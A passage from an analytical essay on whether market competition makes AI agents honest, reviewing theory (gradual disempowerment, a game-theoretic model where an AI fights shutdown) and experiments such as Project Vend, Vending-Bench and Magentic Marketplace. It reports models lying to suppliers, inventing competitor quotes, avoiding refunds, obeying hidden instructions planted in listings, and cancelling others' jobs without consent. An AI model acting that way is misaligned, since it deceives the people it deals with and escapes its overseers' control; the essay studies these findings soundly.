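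In the earlier example, honest shops grew by 10 percent a year and dishonest ones by 50 percent, minus any that customers caught. Human shops need time to find premises and train staff, but an AI-run firm can copy its manager exactly, so suppose the same growth takes a month instead of a year.

| Dishonest firms caught each month | Honest firms after a year, from 100 | Dishonest firms after a year, from 100 |
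|---|---|---|
| 30 for every 100 at the start of the month | 314 | 892 |
| 50 for every 100 at the start of the month | 314 | 100 |

Speed makes it more important to detect misconduct reliably. Market selection also works only if firms differ. If nearly all of them use the same two or three models, customers who leave one firm may find that the same model runs the next one.

Arbel and colleagues also rely on selection, but to make companies respond predictably to fines. They expect A-corps whose managers delegate to agents with conflicting goals to waste their resources and fail, leaving companies that each pursue one coherent set of goals. But a company can also pursue fraud coherently, and it will survive if it earns more from fraud than it pays in damages.

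Competition may also remove human supervisors. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect firms that insist on strict human oversight to lose to firms that let AI decide, because AI will decide faster and often better. Competition favors oversight only if going without it costs firms a lot in lost sales or legal penalties.

### Can a model form a habit?

Most AI models cannot form habits through trade, because their developers fix the weights before anyone uses the models, and making sales does not change those weights. A model may keep notes on its customers, but these resemble a merchant's ledger more than his character. Trading changes the model itself only if the developer trains it further on records of its sales.

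In reinforcement learning, a model generates many responses, and training strengthens whatever scores well. This is close to the old account of habit, in which rewarded conduct becomes habitual, and it has the same weakness. If the score is profit, cheating that nobody notices also scores well, so training strengthens it too. The developer therefore has to detect cheating during training at least as well as customers would, and preferably better.

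Before any of this, models also learn from human writing in a stage called pretraining, including sermons, contracts, merchants' handbooks and many descriptions of successful fraud. A model could pick up norms of honest dealing from this material without ever selling anything, much as young people near Ethiopian livestock markets seem to have learned cooperation from their parents. Arbel and colleagues count pretraining as only one source of an AI system's goals. Reinforcement learning, instructions from developers and users, and stored memories also shape those goals, and no human fully controls or observes the result.

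A model may have nothing like shame, but, like Kant's rule-following shopkeeper, it might not need it. It does need to keep following the rule when it has good reason to think nobody will check. Salib and Goldstein cite a proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues to train AI systems to obey the law for its own sake. Salib and Goldstein would also let courts take money or freedoms from a system that breaks the law, so that the law does not depend on the training having worked.

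Trained norms have an advantage over upbringing because a developer can give them to every copy of a model at once, but they are also easier to remove. If a clerk's honesty costs the owner money, he has to dismiss the clerk, who leaves knowing what the owner wanted. With a model, he can instead rewrite its instructions or rent a less scrupulous one. Competition will push him to do so if customers cannot see the difference.

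### No one to refuse or report

An AI sales agent can remember the names of a buyer's children and be polite at any hour, but it can do the same for every other buyer. If the buyer grows fond of the agent, that fondness may protect the seller without protecting the buyer.

The more serious loss is the check that employees place on fraud. A large fraud usually needs help from bookkeepers, drivers or warehouse staff, any of whom might refuse or report it. If ten employees know about a fraud and each independently has a 10 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one reports it is 65 percent. Ten copies of one model, with the same instructions and the same evidence, will tend to make the same choice, so the chance may stay near 10 percent. A model can refuse an order, and a developer can train it to report crimes. But the owner can delete the conversation and ask again in different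 words, whereas a bookkeeper would remember the first request.

Kulveit and colleagues make the same point about governments. Even a dictator needs officials and soldiers, who can question or refuse his orders. AI systems could do much of their work without forming independent centres of power.

Bribery, rigged bids and jobs for relatives also depend on personal ties, so they may be less common in a firm whose purchasing agent is an AI with no relatives to favor. But Arbel and colleagues expect AI managers to prefer agents that share their goals. Such agents could cooperate closely in honest or dishonest business, just as trusted colleagues can.

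### Will institutions still need people?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people to function. People influence these systems explicitly, by voting or choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems need their work, taxes and cooperation. Kulveit and colleagues think the implicit influence may matter more, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a society without it.

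Firms make coffee for people because people have money, and most people have money because firms need their work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70 percent of the economy, and for over a century about 60 percent of national income has gone to labour. States have similar reasons to educate their citizens and listen to them. A government that lives on oil revenue instead of taxes has less need to listen.

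Firms have weaker commercial reasons to be considerate to people if AI systems do the work. Competition can bring this about without any AI rebelling, since each firm replaces its staff to keep up with its rivals and each state automates to keep up with its neighbours. At first people may grow richer while losing influence. Later, in the worst case, they may be unable to afford land or energy because AI-run firms can use both more profitably. An AI-run firm that buys from and sells to other AI-run firms would have no commercial reason to be considerate to anyone.

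One objection is that these systems check each other, so a state could tax AI-run firms and share out the money. Kulveit and colleagues answer that citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. A system can also influence the ones meant to check it, as when tobacco companies used their profits to shape both government policy and public attitudes.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios of this kind for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose their influence. The criticism is fair, because a war or a chip shortage could delay AI progress and give people years to respond, but the delay would not restore the need for their work.

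Another objection is that rich countries look after pensioners whom no employer wants to hire, so countries can treat people well without needing their work. But pensioners vote, and the state needs their children's work and taxes. We can therefore infer little from their treatment about a country where nobody's work is worth much.

### Trade as a reason for peace

Salib and Goldstein are more hopeful about dependence. They consider AI systems that can carry out long plans and have somewhat different goals from humans. Under present law such a system is property, so its owner can switch it off or reprogram it, and the system has reason to prevent this. Salib and Goldstein model the conflict with illustrative numbers.

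| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| Humans leave AI alone | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

People and the AI each do better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with 1,000 instead of 3,000. Threatening the AI with punishment does not help, because it already expects people to switch it off. A promise not to switch it off is hard to believe, because people would gain by breaking it. The two sides cannot sign an enforceable peace treaty either, because a successful attack might leave no court to hear the case.

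Salib and Goldstein propose small contracts instead. An AI might design a vaccine in return for some computing power, then make more deals like it. AI systems would need the right to make contracts, own property and sue anyone who harmed them. In the model, each side gains 3 from every exchange. After 1,667 exchanges, each has gained more than the 5,000 it would get from a successful surprise attack.

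That calculation leaves out impatience. Salib and Goldstein say impatience would in general only raise the number of exchanges needed, but it can also make any number too few. If each exchange is worth a tenth less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 30, far short of 5,000. More frequent exchanges can solve the problem. If the discount is instead a tenth a year, 167 exchanges a year are enough, so the AI, like Smith's merchant, has to deal often. Even then, each side does better to attack if it expects the other to, so peace also depends on what each believes about the other. Salib and Goldstein think legal rights would help by showing that humans intend to keep trading.

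AI systems also have to want something that people can provide. Salib and Goldstein argue that they might, because of comparative advantage. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she gains by paying an accountant $300 because she can earn $500 in that time. In the same way, an AI that is better than people at everything might still hire them to maintain its computers, if doing the work itself used up scarce chips. People don't need chips to live, but they do need energy, and an AI short of energy would gain more by taking theirs than by hiring them. Salib and Goldstein accept this, and they also accept that an AI powerful enough to win a war while losing almost nothing would have no reason to trade.

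Rights might help an AI become that powerful, since it could spend its earnings on weapons or improving itself. Salib and Goldstein would therefore forbid AI systems from improving themselves without human oversight, and give them no right to copy themselves freely or keep secrets. Penalties would depend on how much power a violation could bring the AI, even if the violation had not yet harmed anyone. Regulators would have to detect such violations, which will become more difficult if models keep getting harder to monitor.

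Salib and Goldstein cite Jha's study of Indian ports as evidence that trade brings peace. But trade was associated with peace there only where Hindus could neither seize nor copy the Muslim traders' business. AI developers are trying to copy as many human skills as they can. Jha's result therefore supports their proposal only as long as people can do something that AI systems cannot easily do for themselves.

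Both arguments rest on whether AI systems will need people, and for how long. Kulveit and colleagues expect the need to fade as AI improves, while Salib and Goldstein think it could last well after AI surpasses people at every task. Being needed also protects people only where nobody can force them to work or take their property. Harari raised this danger when he reminded Milei that the Dutch East India Company burned down the port of Jayakarta in 1619. Milei replied that the company could do this because the state had given it an army and the power to govern, whereas an ordinary company has to obey the law. His answer is sound as long as the courts and police answer to people, and Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this will continue once AI systems do most of the work of courts and police.

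## How honestly have AI agents traded so far?

By 2025 companies were letting AI agents run small shops, bargain with suppliers and buy things for customers, so there is now some direct evidence of how they trade. Most of it comes from simulations. Each result is also specific to the model tested, and developers replace their models every few months.

### Fairness games that cost a model nothing

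The earliest tests used games that economists play with people. In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, the economist John Horton (2023) gave versions of GPT-3 a series of choices between two ways of dividing money. A single sentence of instruction could change how the most capable version chose. It tended to pick the more equal division when told that it cared only about fairness, and the division that paid it most when told that it cared only about its own payoff.

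Qiaozhu Mei and colleagues (2024), in *A Turing test of whether AI chatbots are behaviorally similar to humans*, had two versions of ChatGPT play the dictator, ultimatum and trust games, among others. They compared the chatbots' choices with those of tens of thousands of people from more than 50 countries. Where the chatbots differed from typical players, they were usually more generous and cooperative. The older version gave away more in the dictator game when it had to explain its choice, or when the instructions mentioned that a host was watching.

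OpenAI has long since replaced these models, but newer ones also have no use for the money in these games. Unlike a person dividing a day's wage, a model loses nothing by giving half away, so its offer shows at most which division it treats as appropriate. Its training text probably also included descriptions of these games. Neither study varied how much trading a model had done, so neither can show whether markets make models more honest.

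### A shopkeeper that gave too much away

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had a version of the model Claude, which they named Claudius, run a small shop in Anthropic's lunchroom. Its instructions, which Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, told it to generate profits and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, set prices and chat with its customers, who were Anthropic's employees.

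Claudius, then running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, lost money. Employees talked it into selling them tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and at one point it claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. Anthropic concluded that it "would not hire Claudius".

In the second phase of *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic moved Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, gave it better tools, and opened machines in New York and London. Weekly losses became rare, but the shop still could not reliably make a profit on even its most popular items.

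Claudius also became more reliable. In the first phase it quoted low prices and over-optimistic delivery times. Anthropic then instructed it to check both before answering, after which it quoted higher prices and longer waits that were more realistic. The improvement came from this checklist and better research tools rather than fear of losing customers.

To stop the giveaways, Anthropic gave Claudius an AI manager called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80 percent and free items by half. But Cash tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which cost the shop the full price, and it approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them. It also set a revenue target of $15,000 for the quarter and miscalculated how much of it was left to earn. Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses, so it was poor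 at catching Claudius's mistakes.

Claudius had more trouble with other people's dishonesty than with its own. It believed an employee who claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for a particular name for the manager, and it ended up announcing that a staff member called Mihir was the new chief executive. Claudius and Cash were also ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, until someone told them that a 1958 law bans such contracts. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius offered that employee a job as a security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. The onion contract and the job offer were mistakes of ignorance, but both would have been illegal.

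Anthropic suspects that training the models to be helpful caused many of these problems, because they made business decisions like "a friend who just wants to be nice". Claudius was too generous, unlike Montesquieu's traders, who insisted on every penny. Its customers were unusual, though, since many of them worked for Anthropic and were trying to trick it for fun. When Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters try the same thing, they found creative ways to get free goods.

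### Lies to suppliers in a simulated year

Andon Labs also built Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model runs a vending-machine business. The second version lasts a simulated year and includes suppliers that try to take advantage of the model, and each model's result is the average of five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. The model starts with $500 and is scored only on its final bank balance, according to TechFeed, a Japanese news site. In a competitive version called the Arena, several models run machines at the same place and can email, trade with and pay one another. When Andon Labs tested Claude Mythos Preview there, the instructions included a threat to shut down agents that earned too little, according to a summary titled *Andon Labs*, which is based on Anthropic's safety report for that model.

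Under this scoring, paying a refund or telling a supplier the truth helps a model only if it eventually brings in money. Claude World, a fan site, reports that in February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 told a supplier it was a loyal customer buying more than 500 units a month from that supplier alone, and got 40 percent off the price. In fact it had been buying from others, and it placed only one more order with that supplier. It also invented quotes from competitors, and in its end-of-year review it listed "refund avoidance" among its successes. Adam Smith would have expected the lie about loyalty from someone who seldom deals with the same supplier.

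Later models behaved differently. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Andon Labs found no deception by that model in May. In June, Claude Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that another distributor had quoted a lower price, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026). In July, Claude Opus 5 also invented such quotes, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. It paid customers $8.54 in refunds across six Arena runs and broke 11 price truces with rivals. By contrast, Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* calls OpenAI's GPT-5.5 "basically clean".

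| Model | Did it lie to suppliers? | How it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Andon Labs found no deception | Worse than earlier Claude models |
| GPT-5.5 | "Basically clean" | Won its Arena round by charging less |
| Claude Fable 5 | Yes | Behind Opus 4.7 alone; behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 in the Arena |
| Claude Opus 5 | Yes | Best score so far alone, $11,182; second in the Arena with about $7,000, behind GPT-5.6 Sol with $7,400 |

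Lying does not explain which models did well. Opus 5 lied and earned more on its own than any earlier model. Fable 5 also lied but came last in its Arena rounds, while GPT-5.5 won by offering customers lower prices. A false quote might save a few dollars on crisps, but good pricing and stock control probably matter more over a year.

All these models aimed to finish with as much money as possible, but only some lied, so that aim alone cannot explain the lying. The difference probably comes from how their developers trained them. Claudius was also instructed to make a profit, yet it gave its stock away. This comparison is rough, because Claudius dealt with real people who pestered it for discounts, and the Arena results come from a handful of runs against different rivals.

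The effect of the market itself is harder to isolate. TechFeed notes that five days before the Arena results for Opus 5 came out, Anthropic had described the model as having the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among recent models. Perhaps a commercial target brings out dishonesty that other tests miss. A cleaner experiment would run the same model through the same year with different instructions, such as to deal honestly even at a loss.

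Simulations may also overstate how badly a model would treat real customers. In one run, Fable 5 wrote that it could reasonably skip a payment because the customers were part of the simulation. But even an agent that lies only when it believes nobody can be harmed could cheat real people, because it may find it hard to tell a real shop from a simulated one.

Fable 5 also refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it do so. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depend less on how much harm an act does than on how easily someone would detect it. If so, the model would resemble the London grocer Francis Newton in this respect. A simpler explanation is that training may have dealt with fraud more explicitly than with bluffing a supplier, which human buyers do all the time.

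### How much of the business did AI run?

None of these trials produced a real business that ran without people. By August 2025 Andon Labs had placed seven real vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, with sales of more than $14,000, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). The agents decided what to stock, what to charge and where to buy it, and Andon Labs' staff could help with ordering and restocking for a fee. Claudius had to check with a person before making purchases, and Anthropic's employees kept having to rescue it from bad deals.

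Andon Labs has since opened a shop, Andon Market, where customers have to call an AI named Luna to complete a purchase. The company requires the call because it wants people to know what it is like to buy something from an AI, not for any technical reason.

In the real shops tested so far, the AI managers worked for human owners who could step in at any time. That supervision may partly explain whatever honesty the managers showed.

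### Buyers that take the first offer

Customers' agents may determine whether honest sellers prosper. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which AI agents act for both buyers and sellers. In its larger version, agents for 100 customers deal with agents for 300 businesses. A customer might want crispy flautas from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music, and the agent has to find one, ask about prices and pay.

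The researchers wrote false claims into some businesses' descriptions, such as fake awards, invented reviews and warnings of food poisoning at rival restaurants. They also hid instructions in the text that told buyers' agents to choose a particular business. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to both tactics. GPT-4o and two small open models were vulnerable, and hidden instructions often led them to send all their payments to the dishonest business. If buyers relied on agents this vulnerable, dishonest firms would take customers from honest ones.

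When three businesses made offers, even the more careful models accepted the first one 60 to 100 percent of the time and almost never the third. A restaurant would therefore gain more by answering faster than by cooking better or charging less. When search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers using Claude Sonnet 4 got about 65 percent less benefit, and those using GPT-5 with little reasoning allowed got 44 percent less.

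This experiment shows how well buyers' agents would punish dishonesty, and some models hardly punished it at all. It cannot show whether competition makes a selling agent dishonest, because the researchers scripted the lies. Reputation also could not have any effect, because the market was static and no agent learned from a bad purchase or went back to a restaurant that had treated it well.

### Training a model to win customers

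In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested AI sellers by training two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on customers' preferences. For each of 1,024 electronic products, a model wrote two sales pitches, and 20 customers simulated by GPT-4o-mini chose between them. The researchers then trained the model on the pitch that most customers preferred. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the customers' comments on both pitches.

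Each trained model then competed with its original version over another 1,024 products, and GPT-4o checked the pitches against the product descriptions for misleading claims. One trained model said a watch case was made of soft silicone, which the description did not mention.

| Model and training | Contests won against the original | Misleading pitches before | Misleading pitches after |
|---|---|---|---|
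| Qwen, winning pitches | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, pitches and comments | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Llama, winning pitches | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, pitches and comments | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |

El and Zou summarize their results as a 6.3 percent gain in sales alongside a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The rise in deception is also smaller than it sounds, from 2.28 to 2.60 percent of pitches, or about three more misleading pitches in a thousand.

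The table also gives reason to doubt that deception won the customers. Qwen's misleading pitches increased the most, yet Qwen won hardly any more contests than before. Llama gained the most when its deception rose the least. In a separate test, people preferred Llama's trained pitches to the originals in 520 of 925 comparisons, but that may be only because they found the trained pitches better written.

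Still, misleading claims increased in all four cases, despite instructions to stay truthful. So the cause was the training, which rewarded only what customers liked at first sight. The simulated customers never received the watch case, so they couldn't discover that it wasn't silicone and return it. If complaints and returns had counted against a pitch, the same method might have taught the models to be more accurate. El and Zou ran similar contests for social media posts, and competing for an audience evidently did not affect every model the same way. Disinformation nearly tripled for Qwen, from 1.66 to 4.79 percent of posts, but fell for Llama, from 7.78 to 5.53 percent.

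### Agents that know each other's past

A few experiments have given agents a record of how others have behaved, which the shops and markets above mostly lacked. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had groups of agents play a giving game. One agent decides how much of its money to give to another, which receives twice that amount. The giver gets nothing back from that partner, but later partners can see how it has behaved and treat it accordingly. After several rounds, the richer half of the group survives, and new agents receive the survivors' strategies as advice.

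Agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous over the generations and ended up richer. Those running on GPT-4o did not, and those on Gemini 1.5 Flash fell in between. When Vallinder and Hughes let agents pay to punish others, only the Claude groups benefited. All the models had the same rules and rewards, so a public record and the survival of successful agents were not enough to produce cooperation, which also depended on the model.

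Repeated dealing can make a model unforgiving as well as reliable. Elif Akata and colleagues (2025) found in *Playing repeated games with large language models* that GPT-4 never cooperated again in a repeated prisoner's dilemma once its partner had defected. This deters cheating, but a customer who behaved the same way would permanently drop a supplier for sending one wrong box by mistake.

These are old models playing for points, and newer experiments on sustaining cooperation have a similar limit. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) points out that such studies score the payoffs in a game rather than what a user gets. An obvious next step would be to run the Vending-Bench Arena with suppliers who tell each other which buyers lie.

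### Agents working in groups

A firm run by AI would probably use many agents, so how they behave together matters as well as how honest each one is. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of nine, each with a manager and eight programmers. One task was to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both.

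Teams mostly sacrificed more safety than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's software caught a smaller share of the cases than the single agent's did, by 59 percentage points. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and only about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. In another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, about 3 points. A model's behavior alone, or in one kind of team, is therefore a poor guide to its behavior in another kind of team.

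Teams behaved worse in the sepsis task mainly because each agent kept to its own part of the job. They tested the finished program less often, noticed fewer dangerous errors, and more often left the ones they noticed for someone else to fix. These differences accounted for 84 percent of the gap, but they explained much less in the news task. People in the eight-person mouse experiment also behaved worse in groups, but they had 10 euros to gain. The agents had nothing to gain, so the cause was how the researchers had divided the work.

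Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, nor did giving them a group chat. The best remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change anyone's work, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements first. A similar role helped teams writing consulting proposals, some of them for clients with dubious aims such as evading sanctions. With Opus 4.1, teams wrote less ethical proposals than a single agent did, but adding an independent ethics lead made the teams' proposals more ethical than the single agent's.

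Those teams had a common goal, whereas Paliskara and colleagues studied agents that each served a different person but shared something, such as a group food order or a computing budget. This is closer to a market, although nobody bought from or sold to anyone else. When four or more people's assistants arranged a meal or a trip together, at least one agent made an unsupported claim about a person in 58 percent of runs with Claude Opus 5 and 53 percent with Claude Sonnet 5. Another AI identified these claims, and the researchers did not check its judgements against people's. They also did not find that the unsupported claims caused the groups' poor results.

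Much of the trouble came from agents placing the order before they had read the others' messages, rather than from dishonesty. When the researchers reran failed attempts and blocked the order until the agent had read every message, Opus 5 got the outcome right in 73 percent of them, compared with 46 percent in reruns without the block.

In the computing task, agents could cancel or shrink other people's jobs to make room for their own. GPT and Qwen agents did this without consent about four to seven times per run, and the group as a whole usually achieved more in those runs. Opus 5 never did this, although it invented quotes and withheld refunds when it ran a vending machine.
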